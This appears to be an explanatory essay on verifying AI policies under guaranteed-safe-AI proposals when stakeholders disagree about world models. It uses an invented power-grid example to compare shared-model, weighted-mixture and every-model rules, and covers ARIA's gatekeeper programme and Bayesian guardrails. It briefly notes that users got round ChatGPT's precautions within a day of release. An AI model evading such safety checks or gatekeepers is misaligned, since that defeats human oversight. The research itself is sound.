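# Verifying an AI policy when stakeholders disagree about the facts: one shared world model, a weighted mixture, or every party's own model

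## What does it mean to verify a policy when the parties disagree about the facts?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals that would let an AI system act only after someone has proved that it is sufficiently unlikely to cause harm. The proof starts from a description of the world in which the system will act, including how equipment fails, how demand changes and how people respond. The parties who must accept the result, such as a grid operator, a regulator and the towns the grid supplies, may describe that world differently. Two correct proofs can then show that the same policy is safe under one party's description and unsafe under another's.

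When the parties disagree about the facts, they need a rule for verifying the policy. Three obvious options are to test it against one model adopted on behalf of everyone, a weighted average of their models, or each party's model in turn.

### The framework and what its proofs depend on

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the approach and gave it a general definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They object that developers mostly check advanced models by testing and by red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke bad behaviour. These methods can find failures, but they can't reliably bound the failures they miss. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its precautions within a day of release. They would like AI to improve as bridge-building did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory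 later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

The thing under test is a policy, the rule by which the AI system chooses its actions. Formally, a policy takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. Three further components produce the guarantee:

- The world model is a mathematical description of what would happen if the system followed a given policy. For each state of the world and each action, it gives the possible next states and observations, with their probabilities.
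- The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are unacceptable and how probable they may be.
- The verifier is the procedure that checks whether the policy meets the specification relative to the world model. It may deliver a formal proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges on the right answer with more computation.

Some properties can be verified without a world model. For example, an engineer can prove from a grid controller's inputs and outputs alone that it never orders a battery to exceed its rated output. Proving that blackouts will be rare requires a world model, because the proof has to account for the weather, the demand and the machinery.

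In the formal definition, Dalrymple and colleagues write the specification as a function ψ(π, m) of a policy π and a world model m, with a value between 0 and 1. If the specification concerns a single kind of harm, that value can be the probability of the harm, which is what "risk" will mean from here on. The system qualifies if the value lies in a permissible range, for instance at or below 1%. A policy therefore has a risk only relative to a world model, much as the distance to Paris depends on the starting point.

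A small example shows how much the verdict can depend on that second argument. An AI runs a power grid for a season with two battery banks, and a blackout occurs only if both fail. Engineers analyze such cases with fault trees, which are diagrams of how component failures combine into a system failure. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, if two redundant components fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, then both fail with probability at most 1/n². Party A thinks each bank has a 2% chance of failing during the season, so A's model gives a blackout risk of 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. Party B puts the failure rate at 20%, which gives 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the threshold is 1%, a verifier will correctly certify the policy under A's model and correctly reject it under B's. Better proof technology would not resolve this dispute. Because the redundancy squares the failure rate, a tenfold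 disagreement about each bank also becomes a hundredfold disagreement about the system.

A footnote in the framework paper allows for errors in the model. If the model errs with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proven to satisfy its specification relative to the model should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a 90-day season with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per day, that bound is about 91%, which is far too weak for a 1% threshold. The paper also responds to the objection that the world is too complex to model. It argues that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right as a defence of modelling, but it doesn't help in choosing between two explicit models.

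Auditing does not settle the disagreement either. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a British research programme of that name, requires teams of humans to audit the models, because the models are the "root of trust" for the certification. Auditors can catch a wrong equation or a forgotten failure mode, but they may well approve both A's model and B's if the two differ only in a number that the available records do not determine. Such numbers will be common in the parts of a system that are hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues expect engineers to model some components, such as sensors, very rigorously, but say that the same rigour is out of reach for social phenomena. A power grid includes both circuits, whose physics nobody disputes, and customers, whose behaviour in a cold spell is hard to predict.

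### One model, a distribution of models, or a set

Definition 3.1, the framework's central definition, allows the guarantee to rest on a single world model, a set of them, or a distribution of them. These options correspond to the three rules, although Dalrymple and colleagues do not draw the connection. Let r_A(π) and r_B(π) denote the risk of policy π under A's and B's models, and let t denote the threshold.

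Under the *shared-model rule*, the parties, or someone acting for them, adopt one world model S, and the policy passes if r_S(π) ≤ t. S might be A's model, B's model, or a new one that neither party would have written alone.

The *mixture rule* uses a distribution over world models. Each model gets a weight, the weights sum to one, and the policy passes if w_A·r_A(π) + w_B·r_B(π) ≤ t. If exactly one model is correct and each weight is the probability that its model is the correct one, then by the law of total probability this sum is the overall chance of harm.

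With a set of models and no weights, the verifier cannot take a weighted average. The natural reading is that it must check every model in the set. Under this *every-model rule*, the policy passes only if both r_A(π) and r_B(π) are at or below t. Dalrymple and colleagues use this reading for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and interpretably. The world model can list a class of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must validate the specification for every behaviour in the class. Their formal definition also allows a credal set, a convex set of probability distributions that a modeller uses when no single distribution can be justified.

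Sets and distributions can represent a dispute between parties, but the definition includes them to handle the uncertainty of whoever builds the model. If the evidence supports probabilities, the modeller can infer a distribution over theories from data (the Bayesian case). If it doesn't, the modeller uses a set of theories instead (the Knightian case, after the economist Frank Knight). Parties can disagree without being uncertain in either way. A may be quite sure of 2% and B quite sure of 20%, so a half-and-half distribution over their models would not describe what either of them believes.

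Dalrymple and colleagues ask for collective deliberation on the specification, which should encode society's risk criteria, but they do not say whose models the set or distribution should contain. They add that a regulator, or society at large, could challenge a developer's assumptions, and that certificates against specifications that all parties can audit would help parties with little mutual trust to coordinate. They compare this with nuclear treaties, which states could ratify partly because each could verify that the others were not using civil nuclear activities for military purposes. The comparison is limited, because inspectors can settle what a state is doing at a site, while A and B disagree about what a battery will do next winter.

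### Disagreeing about facts and disagreeing about values

B could come to accept the battery policy in two ways. B could raise the threshold from 1% to 4%, and so tolerate a blackout every 25 seasons on average, which would be a change in values. Or B could lower the estimated failure rate to 10%, at which point the chance of losing both banks is exactly 1%, which would be a change in beliefs. Test results from the batteries bear directly on the estimated failure rate but don't change the threshold.

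Compromise also works differently for preferences than for facts. Suppose that A would accept a 1% risk and B would accept 3%, and they settle on 2%. Each has given something up, and neither is mistaken. If they instead split the difference between estimated failure rates of 2% and 20%, they get 11%, a figure that neither believes, and agreeing on it doesn't change how often the batteries fail. Adopting a compromise figure may still be sensible, but the reason has to be something other than fairness between preferences, such as evidence that averaged estimates tend to be more accurate.

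In practice, disagreements about the facts are hard to separate from disagreements about acceptable risk. A party that dislikes batteries for other reasons may quote a high failure rate, and a refusal alone does not show which kind of disagreement caused it. If B rejects the battery policy, B may accept the common threshold but think the risk is 4%, or may agree with A that the risk is 0.04% but insist on a threshold of 0.01%.

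A theorem Robert Aumann proved in 1976 seems to imply that discussion would remove honest factual disagreement. It shows that two people who share a prior (the probabilities they hold before seeing any evidence) and update it by Bayes' rule must assign an event the same probability if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge, even if they have seen different evidence. Common knowledge is a demanding condition, because each person must know the other's probability, know that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

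The shared prior is the assumption most likely to fail here. Suppose nobody has yet run this type of battery through a hard winter. A treats the good record from milder regions as a fair guide, while B expects cold to be the main cause of failure and gives that record little weight. They can exchange every file they have and still estimate 2% and 20%, because they disagree about how strong the evidence is. Aumann's theorem assumes a shared prior, but whether rational people ought to share one is disputed. Enough winters of data would normally bring A and B together, but the decision about this winter's policy has to be made before then.

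### What ARIA's programme asks for

Safeguarded AI is probably the largest effort to put these ideas into practice with several parties in mind. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, backs it with £59 million. In the programme's founding thesis, Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would model the consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. He suggested balancing electricity grids as one early demonstration. He also saw a risk that developers might certify systems against specifications written without proper input from the people affected, so the programme included a strand on "sociotechnical integration".

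The call for proposals for that strand, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams. It sought, among other things, ways for representative groups to deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risk thresholds, and bargaining solutions for "irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances, and preferences". That list of differences does not include beliefs about how the world works. The call also covered societal risk curves, which plot how often accidents may happen against how many people they kill. Two parties can agree on the acceptable curve and still disagree about the factual question of where a particular grid lies relative to it.

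ARIA later funded six teams, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. One project in this strand is ASPAI, led by Markus Brill. It aims to combine people's conflicting safety specifications using social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions. In the project description, these preferences concern acceptable risk thresholds and safety conditions.

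Brill and two other members of the ASPAI team, Niclas Boehmer and Wesley Holliday, also co-wrote *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy et al., 2026), which shows what this approach can and cannot take into account. The paper is about which options a society should consent to. In one of its opening examples, the operators of an autonomous energy grid decide which actions the system may take without human approval. Each voter i has a utility u_i(c) for every option c and a personal threshold τ_i, and approves the option if u_i(c) ≥ τ_i. The output is a set of permitted options of any size, possibly empty, which is the form of answer a verification rule should give.

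This format can represent factual disagreement. Suppose each party's utility for a policy is minus the policy's risk under that party's own model, and everyone's threshold is −1%. Then A approves the battery policy and B does not, and requiring approval from all voters reproduces the every-model rule. But the utilities now mix beliefs with tastes. The input doesn't record that B's objection rests on a failure rate, so it doesn't show that a battery trial might remove the objection. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) has a similar limitation. It studies how to find a deployment that every stakeholder accepts, or to certify that none exists, from accept-or-reject answers alone, and it treats the stakeholders' differing standards largely as differing appetites for risk.

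In ARIA's second thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges timely international consensus on a gatekeeper less likely than before and shifts the effort towards verification tools and societal resilience. The interest in aggregating preferences about risk remains. Ammann adds that a proof has value only so far as other parties are willing to act on it, as when a regulator accepts a vendor's safety case. This concern is close to the problem of factual disagreement, but she worries mainly about whether outsiders can trust that the proof pertains to the system in question, and whether they can check it without seeing confidential material. A regulator could be satisfied on both counts and still turn the vendor down because it does not believe the vendor's failure rates.

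Ammann comes closest to addressing factual disagreement in a passage on tools for drawing out stakeholders' assumptions, including where several parties each hold part of the knowledge. That sounds like pooling compatible knowledge, which is easier than handling conflicting claims. The published aims concern preferences and thresholds much more than rival world models. This may be only a matter of emphasis, since the programme's aims also include modelling languages that can represent both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and the same languages could hold several parties' models side by side.

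### The running example

A slightly larger version of the grid case is enough to compare the three rules. An AI controls a power grid, the harm is a blackout at some point in the season, and the threshold is 1%. Two parties, A and B, must accept the result, and there are four candidate policies. The example is invented, and these are the risks under each party's model:

| Policy | Risk under A's model | Risk under B's model |
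|---|---|---|
| 1. Batteries | 0.04% | 4% |
| 2. Gas | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| 3. Half and half | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 4. Mostly batteries | 0.5% | 1.3% |

The first row is the two-bank calculation above. The other three rows are assumptions, chosen so that A worries more about gas and B more about batteries. From safest to riskiest, A ranks the policies 1, 4, 3, 2, and B ranks them in the opposite order. The parties disagree widely about the battery policy (one blackout in 2,500 seasons versus one in 25) and almost agree about the half-and-half policy.

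The two banks fail independently given the failure rate. Someone who is sure the rate is 2% learns nothing about the second bank when the first one fails, but someone who is unsure whether it is 2% or 20% learns a lot, because a failure is evidence for the higher rate. A and B are each sure of their own figure, so each can square it to get the probability that both banks fail. Anyone combining their views has to decide at what point in the calculation to do so.

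The example leaves out a lot. A and B agree on what counts as a blackout and on the 1% threshold, so they disagree only about the facts. The policies all cost the same. The verifier computes each risk exactly, whereas a real one could often prove only an upper bound. If the best provable bound on policy 3 under B's model were 1.1%, the policy would fail even though its risk under that model is 0.9%. The policies that pass under a rule form that rule's qualifying set, and the three rules' sets are not all the same. If the set is empty, the grid runs on a default policy, usually the one already in use, which has its own blackout risk.

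## Which policies qualify under one shared model, a weighted mixture, or every party's model?

Each of the four grid policies has one risk under A's model and another under B's. A verification rule has to turn these two risks into a single verdict, and only policy 3 gets the same verdict under every version of the rules below.

### The three qualifying sets

Suppose there are n parties, and party i holds world model m_i. All of them accept the same specification ψ and the same threshold t. Let r_i(π) stand for ψ(π, m_i), the risk of policy π under party i's model, and let Π be the set of candidate policies. The rules then give these qualifying sets:

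- Shared-model rule: Q_S = {π ∈ Π : r_S(π) ≤ t}, where S is the model that the parties adopt.
- Mixture rule: Q_w = {π ∈ Π : w_1·r_1(π) + … + w_n·r_n(π) ≤ t}, where no weight is negative and the weights sum to one.
- Every-model rule: Q_all = {π ∈ Π : r_i(π) ≤ t for every party i}.

If Q_i is the set of policies that qualify under party i's model alone, then Q_all is the intersection of Q_1, …, Q_n. The mixture rule is formally a special case of the shared-model rule, because a mixture is itself a world model, though most shared models are not mixtures of the parties' models. In a mixture, one party's model is selected at random at the start, with the weights as probabilities, and applies for the whole season.

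The next table shows the figure to compare with the 1% threshold under each rule. The mixture weights are taken as given, with A's weight listed first.

| Rule | 1. Batteries | 2. Gas | 3. Half and half | 4. Mostly batteries | Qualifying set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's model as the shared model | 0.04% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 1, 3, 4 |
| B's model as the shared model | 4% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2, 3 |
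| Mixture, 80/20 | 0.83% | 1.52% | 0.82% | 0.66% | 1, 3, 4 |
| Mixture, 50/50 | 2.02% | 1.10% | 0.85% | 0.90% | 3, 4 |
| Mixture, 20/80 | 3.21% | 0.68% | 0.88% | 1.14% | 2, 3 |
| Every model (the higher risk) | 4% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 3 |

The 80/20 mixture, which gives B's model a fifth of the weight, passes exactly the policies that A's model passes. B's model supplies 0.80 of the 0.83 percentage points for policy 1, but the policy still passes. The 20/80 mixture passes the same policies as B's model. Only the even mixture passes a set of policies that differs from both A's and B's.

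The every-model rule excludes the policy each party thinks is safest. A believes policy 1 is twenty times safer than policy 3, and B believes policy 2 is more than twice as safe as policy 3. Policy 3 qualifies because both parties find its risk tolerable.

### Passing every model and passing every mixture

Four general results explain the pattern in the table. They need nothing beyond the definitions and some school algebra.

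**Result (a): a policy passes every party's model if and only if it passes every mixture of them.** A mixture that puts all its weight on party i is simply party i's model, so a policy that passes every mixture must pass every model. For the other direction, suppose that r_i(π) ≤ t for every i. Replacing each risk in the weighted sum by t cannot lower the sum, so

w_1·r_1(π) + … + w_n·r_n(π) ≤ w_1·t + … + w_n·t = t.

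The last step holds because the weights sum to one.

With two parties, the risk of policy 4 falls in a straight line from 1.3% to 0.5% as A's weight rises from 0 to 1. A straight line is highest at one of its ends, so a verifier that checks the risk at both ends doesn't need to check the weights in between.

The result also connects the every-model rule with credal sets. For a fixed policy, each party's model assigns a probability to every possible course of the season. The mixtures of these distributions form the smallest convex set that contains them, which is the credal set the parties' models span. Checking n models therefore covers an infinite set of distributions, so parties who can't agree on weights can get a verdict that holds for every choice of weights.

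Partial agreement on weights may not help much. If A and B agree only that A's weight lies between 20% and 80%, the verifier needs to check just the two ends of that range. Policies 2 and 3 pass at one end, and policies 1, 3 and 4 pass at the other. Only policy 3 passes throughout the range, so the agreement adds no qualifying policy.

The every-model rule has a guarantee that the mixture rule lacks. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members hold theories that fit the data equally well, and one unknown member is right. Averaging their estimates of the probability of harm gives each member equal weight, so the result can be too low if the correct member is in the minority. The highest estimate can't be lower than the correct one. On the grid, if either A or B is right, the true blackout risk of policy 3 is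 at most 0.9%. The guarantee holds only if one of the parties is right. If the batteries' true failure rate is 40%, neither party's model gives a reliable estimate for any policy that uses them.

### How much risk a mixture can let through

**(b) If a policy passes a mixture that gives party i weight w_i > 0, its risk under party i's model is at most t/w_i.** No term of the weighted sum is negative, so party i's term, w_i·r_i(π), can't exceed the sum, which is at most t. Dividing w_i·r_i(π) ≤ t by w_i gives the result.

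At a weight of 0.2, the ceiling is 1%/0.2, or 5%. A policy can reach that ceiling and still pass only if every other party estimates the risk at zero. Policy 1 passes the 80/20 mixture with a risk of 4% by B's model. Because A's estimate is 0.04%, B's could rise to 4.84% before the policy failed.

The ceiling is very loose when there are many parties. Ten towns with equal weights would each have a ceiling of 10%, ten times the 1% threshold they all agreed on. A party whose weight is no larger than the threshold has no protection, so a party with a weight of 1% could be certain of a blackout and the policy could still pass.

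Checking each party's model directly would be better than lowering the mixture's threshold. If the mixture's risk is at most t times the smallest weight, then every party's own figure is at most t. But with weights of 80/20, this means a threshold of 0.2%, and all four policies fail it, including the one that both parties accept.

Bengio and colleagues also divide by a weight, but in a setting where a single learner spreads its probability over many theories and updates it as data arrive. They multiply each theory's estimate of harm by that theory's current probability and take the largest product. This can't be smaller than the product for the true theory, so dividing it by the true theory's probability gives an upper bound on the true risk. That probability is unknown, but they show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ times its starting value, so they divide by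 that instead. If the true theory started with probability 0.2 and δ is 5%, this multiplies the largest product by 100. They acknowledge that the resulting bound can be far above 1, which makes it uninformative.

**Result (c): a mixture never passes a policy that every party's model rejects.** If every r_i(π) is above t, their weighted average is above t too, since an average can't be lower than its smallest entry. Together with result (a), this places every mixture's qualifying set between two others:

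Q_all ⊆ Q_w ⊆ Q_1 ∪ … ∪ Q_n.

A weighted mixture gives weak protection, because one party's approval can be enough for a policy to pass. Suppose the limit on risk is 1% and ten parties have equal weights. Nine put a policy's risk at 1.05%, and the tenth puts it at 0.5%. The average is 0.995%, so the policy passes even though nine parties object.

Result (c) also applies to only one limit at a time. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a specification to combine several linear inequalities on the probabilities of reaching certain states. Suppose the specification caps the risks of blackouts and battery fires at 1% each. A puts the risk of a blackout at 1.5% and of a fire at 0.1%, while B puts them at 0.1% and 1.5%. The policy fails under each party's model but passes under the even mixture, which gives 0.8% for both risks. Result (a) still holds with several limits, because its proof works for each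 limit separately.

**Under result (d), the mixture rule and the every-model rule give the same qualifying set if the threshold is zero and every weight is positive.** A sum of non-negative terms is zero only if each term is zero, so the mixture's risk is zero exactly when every party's risk is zero. The weights must be positive because a weight of zero would remove that party's risk from the sum.

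A zero threshold is the natural way to require that something never happen. The parties then have to agree only on whether the harm is possible, not on how likely it is. All four grid policies would fail. Very small thresholds have much the same effect, because the ceiling in result (b) shrinks with the threshold. At a threshold of 0.01% and a weight of 0.2, the ceiling is 0.05%.

Suppose the specification allows at most a 1% chance of a blackout if there is a cold spell. The mixture's conditional risk is an average of the parties' conditional risks, but each party's weight is first multiplied by the probability that party gives to a cold spell, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. A party that thinks a cold spell less likely therefore has less influence on whether a policy meets the limit. If A and B start with equal weights, but A thinks a cold spell 50% likely and B 10%, A's effective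 weight is five-sixths. A policy can then qualify with a conditional risk as high as 6% by B's model, compared with 2% if the weights had stayed equal.

### Between the average and the worst case

The mixture rule and the every-model rule are not the only ways to combine a list of risks. *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* (2019) treats the average and the worst case as two limits of one criterion, by applying the "entropic risk measure" to uncertainty about which model is right. For the parties' risks, the formula would be

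R_γ(π) = (1/γ) · ln(w_1·e^(γ·r_1(π)) + … + w_n·e^(γ·r_n(π))).

The number γ > 0 controls how much extra influence the higher estimates get. As γ approaches zero, R_γ approaches the mixture's risk. As γ grows without limit, R_γ approaches the highest risk estimate from any party with a positive weight. For policy 4 with equal weights and risks in percentage points, R_γ is 0.98% at γ = 1, which passes, and 1.05% at γ = 2, which fails. Parties who find the mixture too lax and the every-model rule too strict could choose an intermediate γ, but they would have to agree on its value as well as the weights.

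Bengio and colleagues compared rules similar to all three in a simulation. An agent chose repeatedly among ten actions without knowing which of 1,024 candidate formulas determined their average rewards. If a reward exceeded a set limit, the game "exploded" and the episode ended, so the most rewarding actions tended to be the most dangerous. Before each choice, a guardrail blocked every action whose estimated chance of causing an explosion exceeded a threshold.

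One guardrail applied the mixture rule by averaging every formula's estimate, weighted by the formula's probability given the rewards so far. Another took the highest estimate within a set of plausible formulas, whose size depended on a parameter α. At α = 1 the set contains only the most probable formula, which amounts to a shared model. As α falls toward 0, the set grows and the guardrail approaches the every-model rule.

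The experiment ran for 10,000 episodes. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely blocked an action and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. The averaging guardrail prevented all explosions at low thresholds but allowed many at higher ones. Even a guardrail given the true formula allowed many explosions at a threshold of 10%, because the threshold applied to single actions, and a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

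These results are expected given results (a) and (b), but they are little help in estimating how large the trade-off would be on a power grid. A single learner held all the formulas and started by giving them equal probabilities. The true formula was always among them, whereas stakeholders who disagree cannot be sure that any of their models is true.

### Averaging the inputs instead of the risks

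Engineers who want a single model from A and B might average the disputed input instead of mixing the two models. For the battery banks, they would build one model with a failure rate of 11%, halfway between A's 2% and B's 20%. This model is simple to explain and easy to audit, but none of the four results applies to it.

For policy 1, the arithmetic mean failure rate of 11% gives a blackout risk of 0.11 × 0.11, or 1.21%. If the engineers use the geometric mean instead (the square root of 0.02 × 0.20, about 6.3%), the risk is 0.40%. The equal mixture gives 2.02%. At a 1% threshold, the policy qualifies only under the geometric mean. At 1.5%, it also qualifies under the arithmetic mean.

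The mixture gives 2.02% and the averaged model gives 1.21% because only the mixture links the two banks' failures. In the mixture, a failure of the first bank is evidence for B's rate, so it raises the probability that the second fails too from 11% to about 18% (2.02 divided by 11). In the averaged model, that probability stays at 11%, because averaging the failure rates first discards the possibility that both banks are worse than A thinks for the same reason. The error equals the variance of the failure rate, which here is 0.09², or 0.81 percentage points.

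Averaging the input can also overstate the risk. Suppose a single component must work on ten separate occasions. It survives them all with probability 82% if its failure rate is 2% each time, and with probability 11% if the rate is 20%. An equal mixture of the two models gives 46%, but using the average failure rate of 11% gives only 31%, which is too pessimistic. *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand* (2014) reports that when reliability is a convex function of the uncertain parameter, as it is here, using the parameter's mean gives a pessimistic prediction, and that more uncertainty around the same mean can raise the predicted reliability. The mean is a cautious choice in such cases, but not for redundant batteries.

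The error can also be far larger than result (b) allows for a mixture. Suppose A has 80% of the weight and believes the batteries never fail, while B believes each bank fails half the time. The weighted average failure rate is 10%, which gives a blackout risk of exactly 1%, so the policy passes. Under B's model the risk is 25%, five times the 5% maximum that a mixture would guarantee.

Averaging the parties' estimates can rule out a policy that qualifies under both parties' models. Take a fifth policy, which asks customers to use less electricity in a cold spell. A expects 10% of them to respond and B expects 90%. If fewer than 40% respond, the system starts an emergency reserve. If more than 60% respond, the cuts are large enough without it. Between 40% and 60%, the reserve doesn't start and the cuts are too small to balance the grid. Suppose the blackout risk is 0.3% when 10% or 90% of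 customers respond, but 3% when 50% do. The policy then qualifies under both parties' models and every mixture of them, but not under the averaged model, in which 50% respond.

The averaged model can also pass a policy that both parties reject, which a mixture could never do. A sixth policy schedules generation on the assumption that half the customers will respond. If 10% respond, there is a shortage, and if 90% respond, demand drops so sharply that generators trip. The risk is 3% in both cases but 0.3% if half respond, so both parties reject the policy and the averaged model passes it. If the risk when half respond were exactly zero, the averaged model would pass the policy even at a zero threshold, so result (d) fails as well.

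These policies may look contrived, because their risk rises and then falls (or falls and then rises) as one number changes. If a policy's risk only rises with a single disputed number, a compromise value can't reverse a unanimous verdict. But when the parties disagree about two numbers, ordinary redundancy can cause a reversal. Suppose a policy fails only if two banks both fail. A thinks that bank 1 fails with probability 2% and bank 2 with probability 40%, and B thinks the opposite. Each multiplies the two figures and gets a risk of 0.8%, so both accept the policy. Averaging their figures gives 21% for each bank and a risk of 4.41%. The risk is higher because the averaged model has no reliable bank, although both parties believe that one of the banks is very reliable.

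The true response rate may well lie between the parties' estimates of 10% and 90%. If half the customers respond, rejecting the fifth policy is the right decision. That possibility is a good reason to add a third model and test the policy at 50% as well. But it doesn't justify adopting the averaged model, which would mean no longer testing at 10% and 90%.

Using one averaged model instead of the mixture does little harm when disagreements are small. If A and B put the failure rate at 10% and 12%, the averaged model gives 1.21% and the equal mixture 1.22%. Operations researchers have found a similar pattern when choosing policies. *Multi-model Markov decision processes* (Steimle, Kaufman and Denton, 2021) extends a standard model of step-by-step decisions to cases, common in medicine, where competing data sources support different models of the same process. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate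 Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) defines a policy's score in this approach as its average return across the possible models, which corresponds to the mixture rule's average risk. *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* (Steimle and colleagues, 2021) reports that optimising for the averaged parameters tends to lose more the more the models' parameters differ, and may be nearly optimal when they are similar.

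### Mixing whole seasons and mixing single steps

Results (a) to (d) concern mixtures of whole futures, in which one party's model holds for the entire season. A modeller who builds a world model step by step can easily mix the probabilities of moving from one state to the next instead.

Suppose the grid calls on bank 1 and, if it fails, on bank 2. Choosing between A's model and B's once, before the season, gives the mixture's 2.02% chance that both banks fail. If the model is chosen again at each step, each bank has an 11% chance of failing when called, so the chance that both fail is 1.21%. Mixing transition probabilities has the effect of choosing again at each step, so it is the same as averaging the inputs and has the same faults.

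A set of models raises the same difficulty. Researchers in formal verification study such sets with robust Markov decision processes, in which an imaginary adversary called "nature" picks the worst transition probabilities from an allowed set. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain that the worst case depends on what nature may choose. Nature's choice for one state and action can restrict its choice for another unless the set is "rectangular". They also distinguish static uncertainty, where nature's earlier choices bind its later ones, from dynamic uncertainty, where they don't.

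In the dispute over which bank is reliable, the policy has a risk of 0.8% under A's model, under B's, and under every mixture of the two. A rectangular set also includes a model that combines B's 40% for bank 1 with A's 40% for bank 2, which raises the risk to 16%. The policy then fails by a wide margin because of a combination of estimates that neither party believes. Modellers often accept this extra caution. According to *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), they commonly assume that the probabilities can vary independently for each state and action, partly because the problems are harder to solve without that assumption.

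Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition of a world model makes it easy to build such a set by accident, because their world model returns a set of probability distributions for each state and action. If someone enters both parties' figures at every step, the verifier will apply a stricter test than the every-model rule, and result (a) won't describe that test.

The definition allows the modeller to fix this by adding an opening step in which nature chooses whose model is correct, and recording that choice in the state of the world. Every later step then has a single distribution, taken from the chosen party's model. A policy in this framework receives only observations and its own past actions, so it can't access the recorded choice directly, although the batteries' behaviour may provide some evidence of it. The verifier now considers A's season and B's season but never a combination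 of the two, and the four results hold again.

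## How is a single shared model made, and who makes it now?

The shared-model rule needs a model that every party will let the verifier use. A and B could build one together, ask a panel of experts, appoint a modeller, or adopt the model that the AI's developer already has. Any of these can work when the evidence settles the facts. They differ in what happens to a disagreement that remains when verification has to start, for example if A still puts the batteries' failure rate at 2% and B puts it at 20%.

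### Building the model together

People who disagree about a conclusion often agree about most of what leads to it. If A and B divide the grid model into parts and review each one, they will probably accept the same wiring diagram, weather records and fault tree. Their remaining dispute, about how batteries behave in severe cold, is much easier to investigate than whether policy 1 is safe.

How well this works depends on the kind of model. Dalrymple and colleagues arrange world models on a scale, according to how much safety each kind would provide if it succeeded:

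- Level 0: no explicit world model. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and in the way engineers built the system.
- Level 1: a simulator trained on data, whose inner workings are a black box.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system that generates probabilistic causal models. People can test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular models that humans wrote, such as those in the scientific literature.
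- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps drafted with the help of machine learning, that human experts in the field have fully audited.
- Level 4: models that someone has formally proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics.
- Level 5: no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

A probabilistic causal model lists the quantities that matter, which of them affect which, and how strongly. This suits joint review, because B can object to just the link between cold and battery failure. With a level 1 simulator, B could object only to the outputs.

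Level 2 suggests that A and B could also use their own models as test cases, and refuse any learned system that gives either model too little credence. Dalrymple and colleagues don't say how much credence is enough, so the parties would have to decide that themselves.

The top two levels don't end the argument for a power grid. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics leaves out facts about starting conditions, such as the details of human cells that determine whether a molecule is toxic. A and B could accept the same physics and still disagree about the condition of the cells inside each battery. Level 5 has no model to disagree about, but without a model nobody can prove that blackouts will be rare. Level 3 is therefore probably the best that A and B can hope for.

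Dalrymple, writing online as davidad, had earlier sketched how large-scale joint modelling might work in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He proposed that AI services draft the descriptive models, so that people's work becomes more like reviewing code than writing it. Some services would look for sequences of events that the current model allows but that people would find very surprising. For B, one such sequence might be a month of hard frost in which both battery banks work normally. A version-control system, like those programmers use, would record each edit, which stakeholders had reviewed it, where people defer to each other and where they "agree to disagree".

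The record shows whether the parties deferred or agreed to disagree, which a signature alone would not. If B defers to A on the wiring, B has accepted A's competence and the question is closed. If they agree to disagree about cold weather, neither has accepted the other's judgment, and a regulator can see from the record that the safety certificate depends on a disputed link.

But the verifier can't tell from the record which failure rate to use. A possible answer is implicit in the sketch. Its formal world model is a large class of models, described by credal sets, so both failure rates could stay in it. The verifier would then test the policy against both, which would apply the every-model rule inside what looks like a single shared model.

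The rest of the design deals with preferences. A "bargaining solver" calculates how much each stakeholder would gain from each policy and picks a compromise. The stakeholders then decide whether to deploy it, perhaps by weighted majority vote. B could lose that vote because it expects more blackouts than A does, without anyone having tested whose expectation is right.

In 2024 davidad added a note calling the draft largely outdated, but the interest in version control continued in ARIA's programme. In the *Programme Discussion Report* (Dalrymple, 2024), he says that existing languages for "digital twins", which are computer replicas of physical systems, can't adequately express or version-control probabilistic models of real systems. Ammann wants software that, when two edits clash, identifies the constraint they violate, not just the lines of text that differ. For example, if the model allows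 one failure rate per battery, an edit entering 2% and another entering 20% would clash. The software would show exactly where the parties disagree, but someone would still have to choose between the two rates.

### Asking a panel of experts

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is the best-known way to get one estimate from many experts. A facilitator asks each expert for an estimate privately, sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and invites the experts to revise their estimates. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much or time runs out. Anonymity makes it harder for the most senior person to sway the rest. In a newer variant, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), the experts make private estimates, discuss their reasons, and then estimate privately again. The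 facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically.

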